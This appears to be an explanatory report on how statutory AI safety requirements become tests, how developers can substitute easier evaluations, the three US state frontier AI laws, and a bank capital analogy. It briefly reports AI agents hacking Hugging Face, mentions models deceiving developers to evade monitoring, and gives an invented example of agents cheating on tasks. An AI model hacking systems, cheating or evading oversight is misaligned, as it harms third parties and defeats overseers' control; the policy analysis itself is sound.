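# Statutory standards for certifying AI systems as safe, and whether they constrain developers' choice of tests

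## How a legal requirement becomes a test, and where an easier test can slip in

Certification is a formal finding that a system meets set requirements. Aircraft and many medical devices need one before anyone may sell them. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and China have written or proposed safety requirements for artificial intelligence, some of which work similarly. A statute can only describe a safe system in words, so someone has to turn those words into a measurement by deciding which test to run, how hard to push, which copy of the system to examine and what score is good enough. A developer that makes these decisions alone may be able to satisfy the law with a test that a dangerous system would also pass. Substitution means replacing a demanding test with a weaker or more convenient one while still claiming to meet the legal requirement.

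Definitions of certification differ on who may make the finding. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by the Certification Working Group, an international panel of academics and industry specialists, reserves the word for a statement by an independent body, usually with a mark or label. Many laws also accept a manufacturer's own declaration, so it is more useful to let the word cover findings by the developer, a hired outside body or the state, and to treat independence as a separate question. Certification is one kind of conformity assessment, which the two main international standards bodies define as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (quoted in Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, *Repurposing the Wheel*, 2023). An assessor therefore cannot certify that a model is "safe" until someone has specified what that means.

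Certification may be voluntary and work as a signal to buyers, or it may be a condition of release, which amounts to a licence. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, sets out the main objections to compulsory certification, which are that AI will be part of so many products that certifying them all would be impractical, and that a licence may protect large established companies from new competitors. However, several commenters, including OpenAI, told the agency that they favoured licensing for the most capable models.

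Many AI laws require only that the developer publish a safety plan and follow it, which is a weaker requirement than certification. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that such plans, often called frontier AI frameworks, typically contain a list of model capabilities that would call for extra protection, a promise to test for them, the protective measures that would follow, and a promise to pause if the developer cannot put those measures in place. A regulator can check that the plan exists and that the company kept to it, but nobody has to find that the model itself meets a requirement. A company could therefore set undemanding thresholds and still comply in full, whereas under certification a model can fail.

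### From the words of a statute to a result

Suppose a statute forbids releasing any frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models) that "gives substantial help with serious cyberattacks". The statute and the numbers that follow are invented. The quoted words are the legal requirement, but no instrument measures "substantial help".

The developer therefore needs a criterion, a measurable property that will stand for the requirement. It could choose the share of realistic hacking problems that the model solves by itself, or how much faster a novice breaks into a network with the model than with a search engine. These criteria can give different results, since a model that cannot finish an attack alone may still be very good at teaching a novice to carry one out.

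The developer picks the first and needs a test. It assembles 80 "capture-the-flag" problems, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. It also decides which software tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, and how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it may use on each attempt, for example 2 million. Because the test measures a dangerous ability, a low score is the good one, and the developer decides that a model passes if it solves fewer than 10% of the problems. The assessor is the developer's own security team. The model solves four of the 80 problems, or 5%, and the company declares that it meets the legal requirement.

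None of those decisions follows from the statute's wording. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The paper recommends making the decisions in a fixed order: state the purpose, define exactly what is to be measured, justify the claim that the chosen test measures it, and only then design the procedure. It also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score. In the example, that favours the first criterion, whether or not it is the better reading of the law, because a hidden string is easier to score than help given to a human attacker.

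The Network's document does not cover studies of how much a model helps a human user, or how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow all of it and still need to get the pass mark from elsewhere. The Certification Working Group argues that governments must set the underlying objective, because the bodies that write technical standards lack the legitimacy to decide what society should demand of AI. The Group expects that technical standards written without that direction will either overreach or leave too much for each company to decide.

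### Forms of substitution

The developer in the example has at least six ways to get a pass for a dangerous model without falsifying any numbers.

| What the developer changes | In the cyberattack example |
|---|---|
| The test | A multiple-choice quiz on computer security replaces the hacking problems. |
| The pass mark | After a first run gives 18%, the permitted share of solved problems rises from 10% to 25%. |
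| The effort to draw out the model's abilities | Each attempt stops at 2 million tokens instead of 50 million. |
| The version of the model | The team tests a copy that refuses more requests than the one customers will get. |
| The reporting | The team runs ten sets of problems and files the one that the model passed. |
| The assessor | The company hires the firm that raised the fewest objections last time. |

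Of these, reduced effort is the best documented for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the security company Irregular to test models with far larger token budgets than usual. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In an illustration from AISI that closely matches the invented case, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Under a 10% limit, that model would pass at the smaller budget and fail at the larger one.

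A small token budget saves little on any one attempt, since an average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, but the savings add up over many tasks and repetitions. Small budgets kept tests affordable and comparable, and until late 2025 extra tokens rarely changed the outcome because models got stuck early. A convenient test can therefore start out sound and become weak without anyone changing it.

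AISI's later paper *More compute, more capability* measures the gap using a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models tested on cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14 hours. On a benchmark of medical questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Even with only 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, so a developer with a model that strong would need some other substitution to get under a 10% limit.

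Evidence on switched versions and selective reporting comes from commercial rankings, where developers want high scores, but the same methods can also lower a score. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model there. The leaderboard's operators said afterwards, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that this version was customized to optimize for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule had specifically forbidden customized entries, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. *The Benchmark Trap* (Schaeffer et al., 2026) cites a later interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little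 bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of the leaderboard's comparisons and found a more systematic practice, in which a few companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. However, their simulations and their tests with their own private variants both showed that choosing the best of several scores inflates the published one.

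Evaluators know remedies for some of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording the exact model version and every setting, keeping the questions used for tuning apart from those used for the final score, and preregistering the experiments, which means agreeing on them before the model arrives. A developer that has preregistered one set of problems cannot quietly report another. But these recommendations bind nobody unless a law or contract adopts them.

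### The arithmetic of choosing among tests

Free choice weakens a requirement even when every available test is a good one. Take an unsafe model and a test that it passes by luck with probability p, perhaps because the test happened to draw problems that the model handles badly. It fails that test with probability 1 − p. If the developer has k such tests and the outcomes are independent, the model fails all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it passes at least one is therefore

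1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 0.05, the unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a single test named in advance. If the developer can run five tests and report whichever it likes, the chance that the model passes at least one is 23%. That chance rises to about 40% with ten tests and 64% with twenty. To keep the overall risk at 5% with ten tests, each test would have to be about ten times as strict, with p near 0.5%. If the law instead required a pass on all ten tests, the unsafe model would get through with probability p^k, which is about one in ten trillion for p = 0.05 and k = 10.

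An unsafe model would pass some real tests more often than the 5% assumed here. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the chance of passing for sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 73.1% chance of giving none on a well-known set of 313 prompts. Cutting that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set in the comparison has 2,100. For a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, 299 are enough. An unsafe model is therefore much more likely to pass if its dangerous behaviour is rare. At one harmful answer per thousand prompts, a developer needs little choice of tests, since the chance of at least one clean result from two independent sets of 313 prompts is already 93%.

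Real tests are seldom independent. They share question formats, software and often authors, so an unsafe model that passes one is more likely to pass the next. If ten tests always agreed, the chance of passing at least one would stay at 5%. If they agreed only partly, the chance would be between 5% and the 40% for independent tests. For example, if a shared flaw lets the unsafe model pass every test in 3% of cases, the tests' other errors are independent, and p is still 5% for each test alone, the chance is about 21%.

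Requiring several passes also protects much less when the tests are correlated. In the same example, the model passes all ten tests about 3% of the time, compared with one time in ten trillion if the tests were independent. A shared token budget can cause this correlation. If all ten cyber tests stop at 2 million tokens, they all understate the model's capabilities, so ten passes may provide little more information than one.

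### Precise rules and open standards

The more the law specifies in advance, the less choice the developer has. Legal theorists discuss this in terms of rules and standards. They use "standard" to mean an open-ended legal command, such as "drive with reasonable care", rather than a technical standard written by engineers, so "open standard" is clearer.

The usual starting point is an economic analysis by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes rules from open standards by when the law gets its content. A rule has its content before people act, while an open standard gets it afterwards, when a court or agency judges what they did. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) illustrates this with water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, whereas an open standard bans the release of "hazardous substances" and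 leaves a later proceeding to decide which ones those are.

A rule takes more work to write than an open standard, because the legislator or regulator must study the substances first. An open standard takes more work to use, because every company has to predict what a court will think and every court has to work it out. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs often in similar form, since the work of writing them is done once and saves effort each time they are applied. Kaplow's example is the disposal of dry-cleaning fluid, which many small shops handle and few could research for themselves. Open standards suit rare and varied conduct, because most of a detailed rule for it would never be used. Rules also tend to produce better compliance, because people can easily find out what the law requires.

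Frontier AI fits neither description well. Few companies release such models and each release differs from the last, which favours an open standard. But the argument that companies will comply once they know the law holds only if following the rule achieves its purpose. Kaplow concedes that this can fail in fields such as taxation, where more detail in advance may help people evade the law. If the law names a test, developers cannot substitute an easier one, but they also know exactly what to prepare the model for.

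Kaplow notes that the difference between rules and open standards may largely disappear when an authority must decide before the conduct takes place, as with a licence, because the authority then settles what the standard requires in advance. An open requirement such as "no substantial help with serious cyberattacks" therefore leaves the developer much more room if the developer certifies itself and a court reviews the matter years later than if an agency must approve the model before release.

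Schuett and colleagues apply the same distinction to frontier AI. A law could use open wording, such as requiring "adequate methods" of testing, or precise wording, such as requiring evaluation under a named protocol. They recommend starting with fairly open wording, arguing that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators can judge a company's practice better than they can write detailed rules for it. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so their recommendation includes close oversight by regulators and third parties. Without that oversight, open wording would leave the choice of test to developers, who have the most to gain from an easy one.

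They expected the law to become more precise as the science matured, and in 2024 they described testing frontier models as more art than science. A precise rule could now cite more guidance, including the Network's and a US draft from January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents that draft as a step towards practices that organizations would adopt voluntarily.

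A legislator need not make every link in the chain equally precise. Kaplow treats the distinction between rules and standards as one of degree, which depends on what people can predict in practice. If everyone knows that a court will rely on a particular government study, an open standard works almost like a rule. Conversely, a detailed law can work like an open standard if it leaves one setting free. A statute could name the 80 hacking problems, fix the limit at 10% and require an outside assessor, but the model in the example would still pass if the developer could set the token budget.

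## Laws that let AI developers choose their own tests

Three American states have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and all three let developers choose the tests, the pass marks and settings such as the token budget. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and in March 2026 she signed a version that closely tracks California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm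 Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that all three laws follow the same template.

Under that template, a developer must write, publish, and follow a frontier AI framework, and report its test results and any serious incidents, but it never has to show that a model meets a safety requirement.

### What the three laws require

SB 53 places its main duties on the largest companies that train frontier models. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each company to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying protective measures, reviewing those measures before release, using outside evaluators and guarding unreleased models against theft. The company must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework. The law firm Davis Polk points out that SB 53 goes beyond disclosure,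 because a company must carry out whatever practices it describes.

When it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must also send the Office summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

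Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the level above which the main duties apply. New York originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. The Illinois General Assembly chose the same lower limits.

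| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

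The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a yearly outside audit. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, but a company that uses an easy test can still comply.

### Who sets the criterion, the test and the pass mark

All three laws define catastrophic risk fairly precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

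After that definition, SB 53 leaves the testing decisions to the developer. The invented company that tested its model on 80 hacking problems, for example, chooses its own criterion, because the statute refers only to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. It can count the problems that the model solves alone and ignore how much the model helps a novice. It also chooses the test and the number of tokens per attempt, since the statute mentions neither, and it can set the pass mark at 10% or at 25%. Its own staff can do the testing, as long as the framework describes the company's approach to outside evaluators and the release report discloses how far those evaluators were involved.

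The company also decides what happens if the model fails a test. None of the three laws forbids releasing a model because of a bad test result. A failed test stops a release only if the company has promised in its framework not to release a model that fails.

The laws treat technical standards the same way. The developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but the laws don't name any particular document. A company whose framework committed it to NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations would have to follow that guidance, while a competitor could describe a different approach and would not have to follow it.

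In Kaplow's terms, a framework resembles a rule because its content exists before anyone acts on it, but here the company writes the rule for itself.

The ban on misleading statements limits some forms of substitution. A company would risk violating it by running ten sets of problems and reporting only the one that the model passed, or by testing an unusually cautious copy and presenting the result as that of the released model. But a company can choose an easy test and report it honestly without violating the ban. It also doesn't breach its own framework by stopping each attempt at 2 million tokens if the framework gives no figure.

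The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to be vague. Davis Polk warns developers that each practice they describe adds to their compliance risk. A company that promises to test every model with 50 million tokens per attempt violates the law if it uses 10 million, while one that promises "appropriate" effort faces much less legal risk, even though its test may be worse.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter, requiring developers to describe their thresholds and assessments "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can make rules. If it uses that power to define "in detail", companies may have to disclose settings such as the token budget, though they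 would still choose those settings themselves.

### When a developer rewrites its framework

Suppose the company's model solves 18% of the problems, and the company wants to raise its limit from 10% to 25%. All three laws allow this. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no agency has to approve the change or evaluate the justification.

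The 30 days also leave a gap, because a company could raise the limit, release the model the same day and publish the new framework four weeks later. It would still have to summarize its results at release, and it could not truthfully claim to have met the old limit. It is uncertain whether the old limit would still bind the company during those weeks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

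Even so, the duty to explain changes fills a gap. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organization SaferAI, compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. When a company publishes no reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had good grounds for a change or was backing away from a commitment. California now requires those reasons, although it sets no minimum for how convincing they must be.

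In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause from its framework. A commitment to pause determines what happens when a model fails a test, so a developer that drops it is freer to release a failing model, even if its tests and thresholds stay the same.

The laws have also drawn companies towards a common format. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI released a new Frontier Governance Framework, written to fit all three states' requirements, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. OpenAI had endorsed the bill. Frameworks with the same ten headings are easier to compare, but the tests and pass marks under each heading can still differ.

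### The case for leaving the choice to developers

Supporters of these laws call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used before the legislature passed SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that legislatures face what they call an evidence dilemma because AI changes so quickly. If legislatures act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write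 better rules.

John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

The history of cyber testing supports them on this point. In mid-2025, extra tokens still made little difference. A legislature that had written a budget of 2 million tokens into law then would soon have required a test that understated what the best models could do. Developers can change such a setting in a day, but changing a statute may take a year or more.

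The argument from expertise is weaker for pass marks. Knowing how to measure a model's hacking ability does not qualify a company to decide how much of that ability the public should tolerate. For this reason, the Certification Working Group wanted governments to set the objective. A law could let developers design the test and still set the level of risk that the test must rule out, but none of the three states has done so.

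The argument from evidence depends on what companies disclose and how the state uses those disclosures. Little of that evidence has reached the public so far. In January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly report on incidents, with the information aggregated and anonymized. California's Department of Technology must also review the law every year, but its required recommendations concern which models and companies the law covers, not how companies should test.

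Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They treat the level of detail in frameworks as something California still has to decide, and they want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure it learns of serious incidents. Two people who worked on their report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in what California decides about that level of detail.

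*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state must rely on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a violation. They might well know that their team chose an easy test, but that choice is not in itself a violation.

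### What the published frameworks promise

The best measure of how companies have used this freedom comes from Stelling and colleagues. They scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

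Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since their criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Their second comparison avoids most of that problem. It combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into one hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it using only practices that its competitors had already adopted.

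Of the four areas they examined, risk analysis and evaluation is the closest to the choice of tests. In their view, a company that does this well first states the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then picks a measurable indicator of danger and sets a threshold. A model that crosses the threshold must have safeguards that reach a matching, measurable level of protection. The company also explains why safeguards at that level keep the remaining risk within its limit, and commits to pausing if it cannot achieve them.

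The frameworks mostly fell short of this. The median score in the area was 17%, and even the hypothetical combined framework reached only 39%, its lowest result in any of the four areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so a company could pass almost any model without changing the threshold. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which gives them grounds to weaken their protections if a competitor does.

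Few companies had anyone to challenge the staff who run the tests. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment was present in the document, not its quality or whether the company kept it. A company with a poor framework may still test its models thoroughly. The study was published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so its results provide a baseline but cannot show whether the law has improved anything.

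### The first disputes under SB 53

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" on the company's own scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were not needed in this case, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was confident it had complied. The Midas Project replied that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

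Both sides disputed the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI's assessment had put the model in the "high" category. If an easier test had placed the model one level lower, the group would have had much less to complain about. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, described what the law requires as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

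In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars can therefore go unreported. This weakens the argument that SB 53 generates evidence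 for later rules, since legislators would want to learn from a break-in by a company's own agents.

Officials turned to other laws. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection, data-privacy and other statutes. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) also quotes a report that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, generating so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

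Newsom now wants to take part of the choice away from developers. In the same week as the lawsuit, he released recommendations from an expert panel. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline requirements, and outsiders would test the models. The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours. The recommendations would need legislation to become binding. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted a bill and wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office.

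### Comparing models on the same test

When the California legislature passed SB 53, it declared that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" from developers. The law made reporting mandatory but did little to standardize the results. If one company reports that its model solved 5% of one set of hacking problems, and another reports 15% on a different set with a larger token budget, a reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

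Such a comparison would be possible if an outsider gave every developer's models the same test. In an invented example, an independent evaluator gives AI agents from three companies the same tasks and counts how often each agent cheats. The first company's model cheats in 1% of runs and the second company's in 4%. The third company's large model cheats in 8% of runs and its small model in 60%.

Because the developers did not choose the tasks, none of them could raise its score by picking easier ones. The results would also show differences between models that a framework may treat alike. The third company's two models differ by 52 percentage points, so a good result for the large one would be weak evidence of how the small one performs.

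Such a comparison covers only the behavior that its tasks test. A model that rarely cheats could still help someone build a weapon, and an evaluator using other tasks might rank the models differently. The figures show that one model cheats far more often than another, but they include no pass mark. Under the three state laws, the developer decides whether 4% is low enough.

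## Evidence from banks allowed to measure their own risk

Since 2007, regulators in Germany and many other countries have let large banks measure the risk of their own loans, much as the three state laws let AI developers choose their own tests. A bank that reports less risk may hold less capital. Regulators also kept a simpler official measure in use, so researchers can check whether it or the banks' models came closer to the losses that followed.

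### How the capital rules work

A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, not borrowed from depositors and others. Losses on bad loans reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Banks tend to want less capital than is good for the public, because deposit insurance and government rescues shift part of the cost of a failure onto other people.

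The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, writes capital rules that countries adopt in their own laws. Its *Risk-based capital requirements* set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, a bank multiplies each loan by a percentage, called its risk weight, and adds up the results. A €100 loan needs €8 of capital if its risk weight is 100%, and €4 if its risk weight is 50%.

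Under the first Basel agreement, from 1988, banks took their risk weights from a short fixed list. A loan to a sound company carried the same weight as a loan to a risky one. The risky company paid more interest, so a bank could earn more by lending to it without holding more capital.

The second agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks replace the fixed weights with statistical models they built and ran themselves, called internal models. The most important output of these models is the probability that a borrower will default within a year, which an official formula turns into a risk weight. For an unsecured loan to a company, reporting a probability of 0.38% instead of 0.54% lowers the weight from 76% to 65%, which reduces the capital the bank must hold against the loan by about a seventh.

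Banks have much less freedom under these rules than an AI developer has under SB 53. Regulators fix the criterion (the probability of default), the formula and the 8%, and the bank designs only the test, which is its model. A supervisor must also approve each model before the bank may use it under the rules, and in Germany the bank had to show that it had already relied on the model internally for at least three years.

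### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) provides the closest comparison of the two methods. It uses data for 2008 to 2012 from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had chosen internal models. These banks moved their loans to the new method one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, they estimated default probabilities both for loans that had moved and for loans that had not, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for those that had.

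| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Internal model sets the capital | Fixed weight sets the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Where the estimates determined capital, the banks predicted too few defaults in all five years, but the same banks predicted slightly too many on average where the estimates had no effect on capital.

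To rule out differences between the borrowers in the two groups of loans, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under a model and the other under a fixed weight. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, and the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of their model-based loans.

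It is harder to tell whether anyone lowered the estimates on purpose, but several patterns suggest it. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year. The understatement was greatest for the safest-looking borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. The banks charged more interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. However, Behn and colleagues had to infer interest rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only about 4% of their observations.

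Behn and colleagues also describe an innocent explanation. Suppose several banks assess the same company, and the one with the most optimistic model offers the best terms and wins the business. The register records the most optimistic of several estimates, even though every bank reported honestly. A developer that reports the best of ten test results creates the same bias, but with banks, competition makes the selection and nobody needs to intend it. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new method, although they might have if banks had simply marked them down. The error was larger in loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues conclude that banks "optimized" the rules, and they say explicitly that they are not alleging fraud.

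Supervisors had approved every one of these models. But they had hundreds to check and examined them one at a time, so they had few defaults by which to judge each one. They also did not see the interest rates.

### Trading losses above the banks' own estimates

Banks also model the risk of the securities they trade, and an outsider can check these estimates within months. The usual measure is value-at-risk, which at the 99% level is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A correct model should therefore average about 0.63 breaches, or days with a larger loss, in a quarter of 63 trading days. This holds however much risk the bank takes, because a bank with riskier investments should report a higher value-at-risk.

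*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013, using 497 quarterly observations. Banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, close to what correct models would produce. But the average was only 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

A sudden crisis can cause breaches even when a bank estimates its risk honestly, so the researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital ratio was one standard deviation lower (a typical amount of variation in the sample), it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. They estimate that such a bank underreported its risk by about 20%.

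A second comparison used the penalties for inaccurate models. A bank faces no special scrutiny until its fifth breach in a year, when it must defend its model to the supervisor and usually hold more capital. A bank that already has four breaches after three quarters will probably reach five anyway, so it has less to lose from another. Banks in that position averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer past breaches. Begley and colleagues argue that the incentive changes suddenly at the threshold, while model quality is unlikely to. However, they had only 24 observations above the threshold, and a bank with many past breaches may just have a bad model.

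The link between low capital and breaches also comes mostly from the crisis years. Without them, it is statistically indistinguishable from zero once the comparison allows for differences between banks and between quarters. Begley and colleagues could not see which modelling choices the banks had made. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, collected data on those choices by hand, including the simulation method and the amount of past data behind each estimate. They found that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. A bank can have a technical reason for any of these choices, so even this pattern across banks cannot prove what a particular bank intended.

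### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a remedy that does not depend on proving intent. A bank may still use its approved models, but it must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the official weights, and the models can reduce the total only so far. This limit is the output floor:

required risk-weighted assets = max(model result, 72.5% of the fixed-formula result).

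Suppose the fixed formula gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50. The floor is 72.5, so the bank must use 72.5 instead of 50. At a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 5.8 of capital, compared with 4 under its model alone and 8 under the fixed formula. If the model had given 80, the floor would have made no difference. A bank whose result is already below the floor gains nothing by making its model more optimistic.

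The floor applies to the bank's total and not to each loan, so a cautious model for one portfolio can offset an optimistic model for another. Suppose the fixed formula gives 100 for each of two portfolios, while the bank's models give 100 for the first and 45 for the second. The models' total is 145, exactly 72.5% of 200, so the floor does not raise the bank's requirement, even though the second model has cut the requirement for its portfolio by more than half.

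In the German data, banks predicted that 0.06% of the safest-looking quarter of model-based loans would default, and 0.53% did. The banks' estimates implied a capital requirement of €1.90 per €100 of unsecured lending, compared with €6.10 at the actual default rate. A floor on those loans alone would have raised the requirement to €5.80.

Across all the model-based loans, however, the average risk weight was 49%, compared with 62% for the loans that the same banks still held under fixed weights. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the models produced risk weights about 80% as high as the fixed ones. A rule requiring the total to be at least 72.5% of the fixed-weight result would not have affected the average bank, even though the predicted default rate was almost a third too low.

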